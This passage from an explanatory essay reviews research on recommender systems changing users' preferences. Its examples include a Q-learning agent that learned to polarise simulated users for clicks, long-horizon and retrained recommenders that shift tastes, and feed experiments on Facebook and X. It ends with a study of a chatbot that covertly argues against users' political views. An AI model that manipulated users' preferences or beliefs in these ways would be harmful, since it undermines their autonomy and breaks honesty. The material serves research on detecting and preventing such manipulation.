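This fairly directly supports the idea that stronger optimisers change users more, at least in a toy setting. As a remedy, the researchers tried repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

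Platforms also run outer processes, such as Instagram's automated search for the weights in its value formula. Companies also keep the versions of a model that do best in tests lasting a week or more. Even if every prediction concerns only the next click, a search that keeps whatever raises visits over a week could favour versions that change people. The toy results make this plausible but do not show that it happens.

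### An agent that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies a recommender designed to account for later consequences. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a series of steps. The specific method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation.

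The simulated service recommends 30 political articles to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns one point for each click. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking either of the others.

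Kasirzadeh and Evans also included a polarisation mechanism, loosely based on field research. When the service shows a user an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click articles from her own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

This could increase total clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose ten right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking a left-wing article to the maximum. Those ten would get about one click, and 20 left-wing articles would then get 15, for a total of about 16.

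The agent learned a strategy of this kind. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried different sources to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, despite the low chance of a click. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles and collected the clicks. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it gave the centrist, whom it could not polarise, mostly centrist articles. The strategy also worked on users the agent had not met in training.

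The manipulation brought little benefit, since a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate earned about as many clicks. Even so, repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. The crude alternative is not entirely harmless, though, because it also shows people a few opposing articles by chance, and some of its later clicks may have come from that.

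### Estimating a change in tastes before release

Before releasing a new recommender, a company might be able to find out how it would change people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method for doing this from records of what past users saw and chose, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the method works backwards from choices. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of tastes she might have. The researchers assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices, and they train the network on how well the two together predict her next choice:

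P(choice) = Σ P(choice | tastes, items shown) × P(tastes | history)

The sum covers all the tastes she might have. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that she mainly likes news and a 0.3 chance that she mainly likes sport. A news lover would pick a given article 80 per cent of the time, and a sports lover would pick it 30 per cent of the time. The predicted chance that she picks it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65.

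The company can then try the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers a list, the model draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, and the program adds both to the user's history. The network then estimates the user's tastes again, and the cycle repeats. After many runs, the company has an estimate of how its users' tastes would change.

Carroll and colleagues judge the result by how engaging the items people chose would be under three sets of tastes: those people had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the service had shown them items at random. The third is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A system that changes people a great deal can do well on the first measure but will do badly on the other two.

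The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Most users began near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes to either place. The table gives the results for a myopic recommender, which counts only the next response, and for one trained on a long horizon. The penalised versions maximised the sum of all three measures instead of engagement alone. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

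| Recommender | Engagement at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its total was 35 per cent lower than the myopic one's. It pushed nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. Users ended up choosing things that would have given them almost nothing under their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly.

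This result fits the case for weaker systems, but the myopic recommender's total was itself 40 per cent lower than the penalised long-horizon recommender's. The penalised long-horizon recommender also did better than the penalised myopic one, so planning ahead helped once the objective counted changes in taste. The comparison favours the penalised systems, because the researchers scored them on the same sum they had trained them to maximise. The penalised long-horizon recommender also had 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised version, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

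The figures in the table rely on perfect knowledge of the simulated users. When the researchers had to learn from records how users change, the method still ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the harmful one's total. They trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender on the learned model and estimated its total at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. A company might choose well between two designs using such estimates, but it could make a serious mistake if it used them to decide whether a single design was safe enough.

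Outsiders cannot use the method because they lack users' histories, so it does not yet refute the claim that they cannot detect manipulation, although auditors have other techniques. The claim is weaker for companies, which have the histories.

### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Penalising every change in taste would also penalise changes that people welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender has to take account of what people think of their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and would presumably be glad if a recommender changed that.

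They also object to using random recommendations as the standard for natural change. People do not ordinarily encounter films, news or music at random, so the tastes they would form from random recommendations are a questionable guide to those they would form without a recommender.

Two examples from Carroll and colleagues (2024) support the main objection. In one, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an app can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. Both people object beforehand and approve afterwards, and the payoffs are the same in both cases: 10 a step for leaving the person alone, −100 for the first push, and 100 for each later push. Most people would probably want the system to leave Bob alone but might want the app to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the payoffs cannot treat the two cases differently.

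Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent first, much as film classifications warn people about a film's content. They accept that this would not end manipulation, because a recommender could try to change what she thinks of her own preferences and then get her consent. Such a system would also need a better model of the user than a simple recommender has.

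### Long horizons, short horizons and clickbait

The simulations suggest that making recommenders myopic is an easier remedy. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that partly supports this for a simplified world with a limited number of situations and no randomness. In that world, the user has one of two sets of tastes, and the system can change the original set into the other but not back.

Let r₀ be the best average reward per step that the system can get while the user keeps her original tastes, and let r₁ be an average it can get after changing them. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then every optimal strategy changes the user once the horizon is long enough, because changing her causes a one-off loss of reward, while the gain of r₁ − r₀ recurs at every step. The larger the loss, the longer the horizon has to be before changing her yields more reward overall. In Bob's case, three steps are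 enough, since influencing him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone yields 30.

A myopic system avoids this kind of influence because it doesn't count the later gain, but it doesn't count later harm either. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the service less afterwards, so a system that counts only the next response will favor it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

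Invented numbers show how a short horizon can favor clickbait and a long one can favor influencing users' tastes. Suppose honest items earn 6 a step. Clickbait earns 10 on the first step and 2 on each later step, because users have lost trust. Influencing users' tastes earns 0 on the first step and 9 on each later step. Over a horizon of H steps, the totals are 6H for honest items, 10 + 2(H − 1) for clickbait and 9(H − 1) for influence. The table compares only these three plans, not mixtures of them.

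| Horizon (steps) | Honest items | Clickbait | Influence | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Clickbait |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 9 | Honest items and clickbait tie |
| 3 | 18 | 14 | 18 | Honest items and influence tie |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 27 | Influence |
| 10 | 60 | 28 | 81 | Influence |

Clickbait earns more than honest items only at a horizon of one step, and influence earns more than honest items from four steps on. With these numbers, honest items never earn more than both. If influence earned 7 a step instead of 9, it would not earn more than honest items until the horizon reached eight steps, and honest items would earn the most at horizons of three to six. A good horizon may therefore exist, but a designer would have to know the rewards to find it, and these differ between kinds of influence. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence is worthwhile only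 at horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

### Why a myopic system may not stay myopic

It can also be hard to tell what horizon a recommender has. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. It didn't plan a sequence of videos, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything the user watched afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues prove that such a system can end up behaving like one that plans ahead. The company repeatedly releases the system, records what happens and retrains the predictions on the new data. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommendations converge on those that are best over the whole period the metric covers.

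An example with invented numbers shows how. A company trains a model to predict total engagement over four items, the current one and the next three. Ordinary items each get 6 units of engagement from new users. A certain video gets none but gives people a taste for conspiracy theories. After that, ordinary items get only 5 from them, while conspiracy videos get 9. The company also shows a few items at random, so it has some data on every combination.

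At first, the system shows everyone ordinary items. The video that changes people leads to a total of 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, compared with 24 for an ordinary item, so the model rates it poorly. But in the data, people who have already changed respond better to a conspiracy video, which leads to a total of 9 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 24, compared with 20 for another ordinary item.

After retraining, the system shows conspiracy videos to those people. The video that changes people now leads to a total of 0 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, which is more than 24, so after the next retraining the system shows that video to new users. The system now follows a strategy of changing people's tastes and then benefiting from the new ones, although no version of the model ever planned more than one choice.

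Several things could prevent this in practice. Long-term effects are hard to predict accurately, users and catalogues keep changing, and platforms filter and re-rank what the model suggests. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how much these factors reduce the effect. Still, if a company truthfully said that its system makes each choice separately, users would learn little about whether the system has an incentive to change them.

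### Crude recommenders change people too

The case for weaker systems assumes that a recommender has to be good at its job to change people. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a model in which the opposite is true. They represent a person's tastes by an arrow p and an item by an arrow q, both of length 1. The smaller the angle between the arrows, the more she likes the item. When she sees it, her tastes become

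p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1. The product p·q is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it, and η sets how impressionable she is. Her tastes therefore move towards things she likes and away from things she dislikes.

The crudest possible recommender finds one item that the user likes a little and shows it to her forever. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the arrows by 1 + η. If η is 0.1 and the angle starts at 60 degrees, it falls to about 34 degrees after 10 showings and to less than 1 degree after 50, so she ends up loving the item. By the usual measure of how much users like what they see, this recommender does almost as well as the best possible one.

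Keeping her tastes where they were is much harder, because even the item closest to them will gradually pull her towards it. The recommender has to show a mixture of items whose pulls cancel out. For example, if her tastes lie midway between two fairly similar items, it can choose between them at random with equal probability. In general, it has to work out her original tastes from reactions that are already changing, then solve an optimisation problem to find the right mixture. In this model, only a capable recommender can protect her from change, provided someone gives it that goal.

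Removing personalisation doesn't solve the problem either. Dean and Morgenstern summarise earlier work that used the same equation and found that a population shown the same randomly chosen content almost always splits between two opposite poles. This is another reason to doubt that random recommendations show how tastes would develop naturally.

The equation leaves out people's boredom with items they see too often, and including it would make the one-item recommender do badly. The result still shows that the case for weaker systems depends on an assumption about psychology. A weaker recommender is safer if changing people takes planning, as in the polarisation experiment, but it may not be if exposure alone changes them.

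### A long horizon on a real platform

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a long-horizon podcast recommender at Spotify that counts listening over the next 60 days. In one randomised test, it raised the time that affected users spent on recommended podcasts by 81 per cent over that period. Spotify now uses the approach for hundreds of millions of people.

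The gain came from a difference between the podcasts people will try and the ones they will keep listening to. Suppose 20 per cent of users would try one show and listen for an average of an hour, while 8 per cent would try another and listen for an average of five hours. The first show gets more immediate plays, but the second brings twice as much listening per recommendation (0.4 hours compared with 0.2).

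This is a large benefit for a myopic system to give up, if listening is a good measure of what people want from podcasts. Someone who finds a programme she enjoys every week is probably better off than someone who tries an episode and drops it. But the test measured listening, which doesn't distinguish a habit she values from one she would rather not have.

The design also limits how the system can influence people. It predicts the habit a user will form with the recommended show, but not how that show will affect her taste for others. It would therefore be ill-suited to learning the strategy of the polarising agent, which showed people articles they disliked to gain from different articles later. Spotify's engineers chose this design for practical reasons. A single recommendation affects months of listening so little, compared with the ordinary variation in people's behaviour, that a general-purpose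 method would have needed up to 120,000 times as much data.

A company that wanted to know whether its recommender was changing people's tastes would face the same difficulty. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still listed as an open question whether reinforcement learning recommenders on real platforms discover harmful long-term strategies. To answer it, a platform could randomly assign users to a short or long horizon, then compare what they choose, and what they say they want, outside the feed.

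### Weaker is not the same as interpretable

Even where a weaker recommender would be safer, an interpretable one might not be. The polarising agent was about as simple as a learning recommender can be. Its inputs were six counts: how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. It had three possible actions, and its only goal was clicks. The counts have fewer than two million possible combinations, so anyone could look up the agent's estimates for a given user in a table. In the terms used earlier, it had a simple model, a simple objective and few inputs, but a long horizon.

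Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this simple method because, given enough training, it provably finds the best strategy. They worried that a neural network might mistakenly settle on a good, harmless strategy even when a manipulative one would earn more reward. The simple method was easier to read, but it was also more reliable at finding manipulative strategies.

The agent's behavior would also have been easier to catch, because its estimates were in a table that a person could read, and a large neural network has no such table. A reader would have seen that, after a run of clicks on left-wing articles, the agent often gave its highest estimate to a right-wing one. That would have been a reason to look further, though the purpose became clear only when the researchers plotted thousands of sessions.

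By contrast, nobody can follow how a huge network that predicts only the next click works, but its training does not reward it for changing someone's tastes next month unless an outer process selects for that. Making the network understandable would not stop it from recommending clickbait.

The facts that best show whether a recommender has an incentive to change a user may have little to do with its model. For YouTube's 2016 system, the most useful facts were its prediction target, which was watch time for the whole session, and how often the company retrained it. A company could publish both in one sentence, even if no one could understand the network that made the predictions.

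## What happened when people were given simpler feeds?

The simplest feed in common use shows recent posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Three studies compare it with ranked feeds among real users.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users around the 2020 US election. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran their experiment without X's help. X let users choose between a ranked tab and a time-ordered one, so the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a tab and paid them to stay on it.

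In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed on Twitter (now X) and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the person about each one, but did not change anyone's feed.

The table shows the three designs. The sample sizes for Facebook and Instagram come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a summary by the public affairs school where Guess worked.

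| | Facebook and Instagram | Twitter | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2020 | February 2023 | July to September 2023 |
| People | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 806 | 4,965 |
| Length | 3 months | A single snapshot | About 7 weeks |
| Comparison | Time order against the usual ranked feed | Both feeds, rated by the same person | Either feed, for users of both |
| Measures | Activity, content seen, surveys | Ratings of each tweet | Surveys, content seen, accounts followed |

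A time-ordered feed has a simpler model, objective, horizon and inputs than a ranked feed, so the studies cannot separate the effects of these four differences. None of them tested a ranked feed with an interpretable model.

### Time spent and content seen

Guess and colleagues found that users with time-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, and were less active there, than users with ranked feeds. Some of the lost time went to other apps that also use recommenders. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that these users spent an extra 5.6 hours on YouTube and 2.2 hours on TikTok over the whole study.

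Gauthier and colleagues switched some X users from the time-ordered tab to the ranked one. Of these, 82 per cent went on using X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the time-ordered tab. Engagement fell slightly among people moved from the ranked tab to the time-ordered one, but the drop could have been chance.

These results show that ranked feeds are good at raising engagement. They provide little evidence about manipulation, since people may stay longer on a feed because it exploits them or because it suits them better.

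On Facebook, showing posts in time order cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People also saw more political content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Untrustworthy content probably rose because time order removed the penalties that Facebook's ranking applied to some low-quality news, along with its promotion of posts that provoke a reaction.

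On X, participants could install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The table shows how the feeds differed. Its first three rows cover the type of account that posted, and the last two cover the politics of the post.

| Share of posts | Time-ordered feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
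| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked tweets also expressed more anger than tweets in the time-ordered feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in that feed usually vary). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents too, by 0.24.

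Because both feeds drew on what people had chosen to follow, a taste for angry accounts cannot easily explain these gaps. But people might still have wanted the angrier tweets from those accounts, so the researchers also asked whether they did.

### What people said they wanted

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated the ranked tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the time-ordered ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed also made people angrier and, by a smaller margin, happier, and it made them feel worse about their political opponents.

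Twitter's own randomised tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Together with those tests, the ratings suggest that the ranking selected political tweets that held people's attention but that they would rather not have seen. This bears more directly on manipulation than time spent does, because it compares what the system selected for with what users said they wanted. It does not show that Twitter changed anyone's tastes, because the audit covered only a single point in time. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

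Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated best of the roughly 20 in the survey. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, and it made people happier. However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other side. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards their opponents.

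A small change to the rule reduced that problem. When several tweets had the same rating, the researchers favoured those without hostility towards political opponents instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed had much less hostility without showing people more from their own side.

This third feed still ranks tweets, but for a different goal. To run it on a real platform, a company would need a capable model to predict how people would rate tweets they hadn't been asked about. The test was also small, and ranking for engagement had picked about half of the available tweets. With millions to choose from, the system might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

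On X, Gauthier and colleagues asked about people's lives more generally. Changing feeds had no significant effect on life satisfaction in either direction.

### Political opinions

Over three months, time-ordered feeds on Facebook and Instagram did not significantly change how polarised people's views were, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics. In another experiment from the same project, researchers cut the content people saw from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third, which had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

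In the experiment on X, moving from the ranked feed to one in time order also did not significantly change any of the political measures among 3,759 participants who had started on the ranked feed.

Switching the ranking on did change some political opinions. About 1,200 participants started on the time-ordered feed, and the researchers moved some of them to the ranked feed. After seven weeks, 25.2 per cent of those who moved called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. The ranked group was also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, and it gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party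 did not change.

Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference between switching ranking on and switching it off. The group that switched it off was three times as large, so a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations would have been easy to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the ranked feed had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their time-ordered feeds than people who had not moved. Someone who later switches ranking off still follows those accounts. A time-ordered feed is therefore only partly independent of the recommender it replaces, because that recommender has already influenced its main input, the list of accounts the user follows.

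Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen time order before the study may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure. They were older and better educated, though adjusting for the measured differences left the results much the same. The effect also seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and it could differ on a platform that promotes other material.

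The X results make the Facebook findings harder to interpret. Nearly everyone in the Facebook experiment had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so switching it off could not show how those years had affected them. Their friends' feeds also stayed ranked, which could still influence which posts the friends passed on. Three months may also have been too short to see an effect. The Facebook results are good evidence that switching to a time-ordered feed after years of ranking does not reduce polarisation, but weak evidence that ranking never affected people's opinions.

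A lasting change in opinion is the outcome in these studies closest to the preference shifts in the simulations, but it may not be manipulation. Participants on X presumably did not expect the ranked tab to change their view of Ukraine, though they did choose which accounts to follow. It is also unclear whether the change in opinion served the system's objective. X may have promoted activists because their posts attract replies, and changed opinions only as a side effect.

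A different ranking can have effects that time order did not. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment on the ranked feeds of 1,256 American users of X. Gauthier and colleagues explain that a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down, which changed how people felt about the other party. The researchers targeted particular content instead of removing the ranking.

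### Facebook's short formula

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The formula behind this change gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like.

Staff could read that weight from the start, but they could not tell from it which posts people would reshare, or how publishers would respond once reshares became so valuable. So a simple objective can cause harm that nobody foresees by reading it.

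The readable formula did help once staff had linked viral posts to misinformation. Reshares had their own term in it, so the company could reduce their weight without training a new model. A system such as Netflix's GenPage would have needed retraining.

This is evidence for a readable value formula but not for an interpretable model, since large opaque models produced the predictions in Facebook's formula throughout. The evidence is modest because the correction took two years and the high weight that remained on comments may have undone some of the benefit.

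An experiment from the 2020 election project suggests that staff were partly right about reshares. In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. According to Princeton SPIA, these users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Iyer's figures imply that they also spent about 5 per cent less time on Facebook. But they knew markedly less about the news, because more reshared material came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Their political attitudes did not change.

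Cutting the weight on reshares would therefore have reduced both misinformation and useful news. To separate the two, Facebook needed a way to judge each source's quality, which makes the formula longer and adds another model.

### A campaign to send people to bed

A simple addition to a recommender can have the opposite of its intended effect. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video apps ran in the spring of 2022. The app had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus to the scores of these videos:

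score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the app's ordinary ranking model and b is a positive constant. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the rule changed at most one of them.

The app applied the rule to a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of them with 100,000 users outside the campaign. During the campaign week, those in the campaign spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night and 2.18 per cent more overall. The effect on night use faded but was still 3.6 per cent in the eighth week after the campaign.

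These averages include many people who never received a reminder. About 18 per cent of the campaign group did, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so one video of less than 30 seconds must have had an effect several times larger than the average on the people it reached.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they would enjoy them until the reminders provided it. The system then adjusted what it showed those users. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, and anime a 2.5 per cent larger share. The share for books fell by 2.4 per cent. The categories that gained most were generally ones that celebrity fans already tended to see. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking rule did not apply to,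 stayed the same.

Because the app chose the users at random, the rise in use is well established, but the explanation is less certain. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent, far less than games, which is odd if the system had detected an interest in celebrities. People who stay up later may also watch different things, so some of the change in their feeds could be a result of the extra viewing rather than its cause. The study also did not measure whether people were glad of the extra viewing or slept worse.

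Whatever the mechanism, the campaign's designers understood the rule they had added but could not predict how users and a learning system would respond to it, and its effect was the opposite of what they expected. An interpretable model might have had the same problem. A nearest-neighbour recommender that regularly recalculated its similarities would also have learned from people's reactions to the reminders, although its engineers could at least have looked up which similarities had changed.

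### Flooding, popularity and gaming

A chronological feed has its own bias, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most. If a user follows 40 friends who each post once a day and one shop that posts 40 times a day, the shop fills half the feed. If the shop doubles its output, it fills two-thirds, even if its posts are no more interesting. The shop can also automate its posting.

Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*, a commentary on the Meta experiments, makes this objection. It argues that a time-ordered Facebook would combine posts from every page and group with friends' comments, with no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". It concludes that time order is not a reasonable alternative to ranking. The same bias toward frequent posters can also favour useful material. On X, news outlets' share of the time-ordered feed was more than twice their share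 of the ranked one, probably in part because newsrooms post all day.

Another simple rule is to show everyone whatever is most popular. Popularity can then reinforce itself, because people choose from what they see and their choices determine what the next person sees. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with an artificial music market. When participants could see what others had chosen, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict, and it depended less on how appealing they were.

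A small example shows why early choices matter so much. Suppose each new listener picks one of two equally good songs, with probabilities proportional to their plays so far. If each song starts with one play, each song's expected share of future plays is half. If someone adds a fake play to one song, the next listener picks that song with probability 2/3. Its expected share of future plays is also 2/3, however many people listen, because each new play raises or lowers its chance of being picked next by amounts that balance on average. If both songs had started with ten real plays, one fake play would have raised the expected share only to 11/21, or about 52 per cent.

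The simulation by Fujisaki and Yang shows a similar pattern in star ratings. Its users tend to review items that already have high averages. A single attacker gives the worst item the highest rating and the best item the lowest. These two ratings do more harm than an attack spread over many items, and they do the most harm when honest reviews are scarce. Users who deliberately look at poorly rated items limit the damage, mainly by keeping bad items from rising.

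Time order avoids this loop because likes do not affect a post's position. On X, the median post in the time-ordered feed had 40 likes, compared with 933 in the ranked feed. Someone with few followers is therefore more likely to reach them under time order, but she can reach other people only if her followers share her posts.

More sophisticated recommenders do not reliably prevent demand from concentrating on popular items either. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, repeatedly retraining the recommender on their choices. They tested systems ranging from a nearest-neighbour method to neural networks. Demand often became more concentrated, although this varied with the system and the market.

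The effect on individuals depends on how researchers measure it. The same group reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) that recommendations made each person's purchases more varied. In the 2026 simulations, people who relied heavily on recommendations also made more varied choices than people who relied on them less. But each person's choices became less varied over time under every system the researchers tested, including the nearest-neighbour method.

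## Does telling users how a feed works protect them?

A platform could leave its feed as it is and tell people how it works. Recommendations would stay just as good, so if the explanation protected users, they would have less reason to want a simpler system. Whether it protects them depends partly on what manipulation is, because some philosophers think an influence stops being manipulative once the person knows about it. It also depends on what people do with the information. They may feel better informed without understanding the feed, or understand it and still be unable to change what it shows.

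### Is manipulation always hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions, without the person noticing. Influence is not hidden if the person could easily have discovered it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice.

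This definition separates manipulation from persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Persuasion and coercion usually happen in the open. The definition also explains why knowledge should help. Someone who knows that a salesman flatters every customer can allow for the flattery. Susser and colleagues apply the same test to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They do not count a nutrition label as manipulative, because shoppers can see it and think about it. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it relies on diners not noticing.

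Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one example, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though she may see exactly what he is doing. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children and knows why she is seeing them, yet she begins to have doubts.

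Susser and colleagues suspect that in most cases like these the manipulator tries to hide the strategy but fails. That fits the father's case better than the advertisers', whose motive was obvious to Zaire from the start.

Klenk also has objections that do not depend on examples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a trick stops being manipulation whenever its target sees through it, even by luck, although the trickster has done the same thing. People who could have seen through a trick would also seem partly to blame for falling for it. And governments could too easily respond by educating the public when they ought to regulate the manipulators. This last objection applies directly to disclosure, since a notice about how a feed works leaves users to resist manipulation themselves.

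Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons she has for doing so. The father would have used guilt whether or not it taught his daughter anything about New York. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later changed "carelessness" to "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

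### A feed that announces its aim

Suppose a video app displays a true notice at the top of every screen saying "We choose these videos to keep you watching." On the hidden-influence account, the app is now less manipulative, because the user knows its aim. But she still does not know why it shows her any particular video. The system may have learned that she watches for longer after midnight if the videos are about break-ups. The notice does not tell her that the app exploits this weakness, and she could not easily discover it by thinking about her own behaviour.

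The notice may also stop working. Susser and colleagues point out that once people are used to a technology, they stop noticing it and attend only to what they are doing with it. Users would probably stop noticing a line that appears on every screen, too. Susser and colleagues also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees. If so, a general notice would help a little, but a message about the midnight videos would help more.

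On Klenk's account, the notice makes no difference to how the app chooses videos. The company wants the user to keep watching, so the app shows her whichever video it predicts she will watch longest. Sometimes that will be a video she has good reason to watch, such as one about repairing her bicycle, but the app would have shown her a street fight if it had predicted a longer viewing time for that. The feed is therefore manipulative with or without the notice.

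Klenk's definition of manipulation, however, is broad enough to include parents who coax small children and officials who design healthy defaults, and Klenk does not treat the word as a criticism in itself. Even a recommender that ranked posts by what people say they want might qualify, since it would act on their reasons without showing them those reasons. Someone who accepts this definition still needs a separate argument that a given feed does harm.

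If manipulation is instead influence that the user does not knowingly accept, a notice can give her the knowledge, but she may still not accept the influence. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up strong feelings. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away resenting the media and the Left. Klenk focuses mainly on the people who post, and leaves open whether the algorithm itself manipulates her. If Marianne could easily switch to a calmer feed and chose not to, it would be fairer to say that she had accepted the influence. Without that option, her continued use of Twitter shows only that she prefers using it to not using it at all.

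These examples are invented, so they can help define "influence" but cannot show how often people resist an influence they know about.

### Hidden and open persuasion

Exposing an influence would protect people if most of its power came from being hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion, but it studied chatbots rather than feeds.

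The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. One of these groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

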